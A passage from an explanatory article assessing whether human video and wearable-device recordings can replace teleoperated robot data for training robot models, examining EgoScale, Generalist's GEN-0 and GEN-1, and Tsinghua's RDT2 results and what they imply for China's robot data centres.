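Each doubling of the data lowers the error by about 0.002. The researchers therefore see no diminishing returns, but the first doubling takes 1,000 extra hours and doubling from 10,000 hours takes another 10,000. The trend also can't continue indefinitely, because the error would reach zero at roughly 3 million hours, although rounding in the published numbers makes that figure very uncertain. The curve has to flatten before then, so it doesn't reliably predict what JD.com's 10 million hours would achieve.

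To test whether predicting hand movements helps a robot, the team gave each version further training on robot demonstrations, then ran it on a wheeled humanoid with 22-joint hands. It attempted five hard tasks: rolling up a shirt, separating and sorting playing cards, using tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. The average score, which gives credit for partial success, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. This is strong evidence that the video helped, since all the versions had the same robot data.

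The robot data were still necessary. Most tasks had 100 teleoperated demonstrations, and shirt folding had 20. The best version had an extra training stage, in which people and robots did the same 344 tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras. This stage used about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data. After it, the model could learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, scoring 0.88. It scored 0.55 at unscrewing water bottles. Without either the video or the extra stage, it failed. The researchers write that human data amplify the value of robot data "rather than replacing" it.

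Yi reports that Nvidia has since trained its GR00T 2 model on far more video, over 400,000 hours, and that average progress on 72 tasks rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The tasks differ from those in EgoScale, so the two results can't be plotted on the same curve.

### Generalist's wearable pincers

Generalist AI collects its data with "data hands", pincers that people wear while they work, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. When the company described its first large model in November 2025, in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, it had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding over 10,000 a week. At CAICT's rate, collecting 10,000 hours a week would take nearly 900 teleoperated robots.

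GEN-0's error followed a different kind of curve, the power law

*L* = (*c*/*D*)^*α*

where *D* is the number of recorded movements used in pre-training, and *c* and *α* are constants for each set of tasks. Unlike EgoScale's line, this curve never reaches zero. CAICT describes this as a law of success rates, but the fitted curve is for errors in predicting the next action. Success rates on real robots also rose with more data, in tests where the evaluators did not know which model they were watching.

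GEN-0 still needed a lot of task-specific data. The best models were post-trained on more than 550 hours of it. Generalist also compared eight pre-training datasets and concluded that quality and variety matter more than volume.

GEN-1 was pre-trained on 500,000 hours of data from wearable devices, with no robot data. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports that each task then required only about one hour of robot data. The table gives success rates in per cent.

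| Task | GEN-0 without pre-training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |

The widely quoted average of 99 per cent matches the results for these three tasks. The company also filmed a robot folding 86 T-shirts in a row without help. As with the battery line, 86 successes support a true success rate of at least about 97 per cent, provided that the company did not pick the best of several runs. A run of 1,800 packed blocks is much stronger evidence.

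The first two columns are the most useful for judging human data because they compare GEN-0 with and without pre-training, and the model is otherwise the same. It did far better with pre-training. The change from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because Generalist added reinforcement learning, human guidance and faster computation as well as more data, and it doesn't separate their effects.

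Recordings from wearable devices may also help robots work faster. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, while earlier models took about 34. Generalist attributes this partly to recordings of people working at normal speed, which is faster than teleoperation.

In August 2026 the company introduced GEN-1.5, which can copy a simple task from one example without further training. A person can provide the example with a hand-held gripper. IoT Tech News reported an average success rate of 59 per cent over ten tasks, which is remarkable for a single example but too low for factory use.

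### The same gripper on a different arm

*RDT2* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to removing robots from the process. The team at Tsinghua University built about 100 hand-held grippers and used them to record over 10,000 hours in more than 100 homes. They replaced the 3D-printed parts of an earlier design with stiffer ones and tracked the grippers with infrared light, which works better than camera tracking in front of a blank wall.

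The model then controlled robot arms that were new to it, without any robot data, as long as the arms had the matching gripper and camera. The researchers tested it in three unfamiliar scenes with newly bought objects and reworded instructions. They made 256 attempts at each task, far more than the ten or twenty common in this field.

The tasks were simple, though: picking up an object, putting it somewhere, wiping a table, pressing a button and shaking something. The scenes were in a laboratory with constant lighting. The researchers write that the success rate "is not high".

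The wins over π0.5 that CAICT mentions came from a separate experiment, in which the team trained both models further on each task. RDT2 then folded clothes in 77 per cent of attempts, compared with 36 per cent for π0.5, and opened a zip in 45 per cent, compared with 13. CAICT's summary doesn't distinguish between the two experiments, which makes it look as if RDT2 could fold clothes on a new robot without further training.

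In all these studies, the developers tested their own models. Nvidia and Tsinghua have published their methods in detail, so other laboratories can check much of the work. Generalist has published less detail, so accepting its claims requires more trust in the company and its videos.

### Are the robot centres obsolete?

If GEN-1's result of one hour of robot data per task held for most tasks, China would already have far more robots in training halls than it needs for recording. With about 100 robots each recording two useful hours a day, the second phase at Shijingshan could record an hour for each of its about 600 scenarios in three days. Repeating this for ten makes of robot would take a month.

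RDT2 needed no robot data for its simplest tasks, which strengthens the case for recording people. The evidence on variety also supports it, since people with cameras can film in thousands of real kitchens, while a centre can rearrange one mock kitchen.

But an hour was enough only for tasks that GEN-1 learned well, and Generalist acknowledges that it could not reach 99 per cent on everything it tried. Leading models also still use robot data in post-training. The amount may be small. One of the mixtures tested in *XRZero-G0* (2026) combined a lot of gripper data with a minimal "anchor" of robot data. But a new hand or arm will probably require a new set of robot data.

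Force is the hardest thing to learn without a robot. Video of a person can teach a model to reach for the lid of a jar and turn it, but only the robot can provide data on how much current its motors need to grip the lid and what its sensors detect when the lid starts to slip. Jobs like plugging in battery connectors, where half a millimetre matters, depend on this data much more than folding towels does.

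The evidence weakens the case for filling the centres with humanoids to record thousands of hours of ordinary tasks, though it doesn't support closing them. The centres would do better to use their robots for the last stage of training, work that depends on touch, and testing. The oldest part of the Shijingshan centre has already switched to recording people.

It is also possible that neither method will be enough. Alan Fern, the Oregon State University robotics professor who called the bet on scale "very unproven", told Rest of World that there isn't yet enough evidence that teleoperation or first-person video can produce a robot that works in arbitrary surroundings. The experiments with human data have made such a robot more plausible, but none of them tested a robot in a wide range of ordinary homes.

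To hedge, JD.com plans to collect a million hours of data from robots along with its 10 million hours of human video. At CAICT's rate, collecting the robot data would occupy more than 800 robots for two years.
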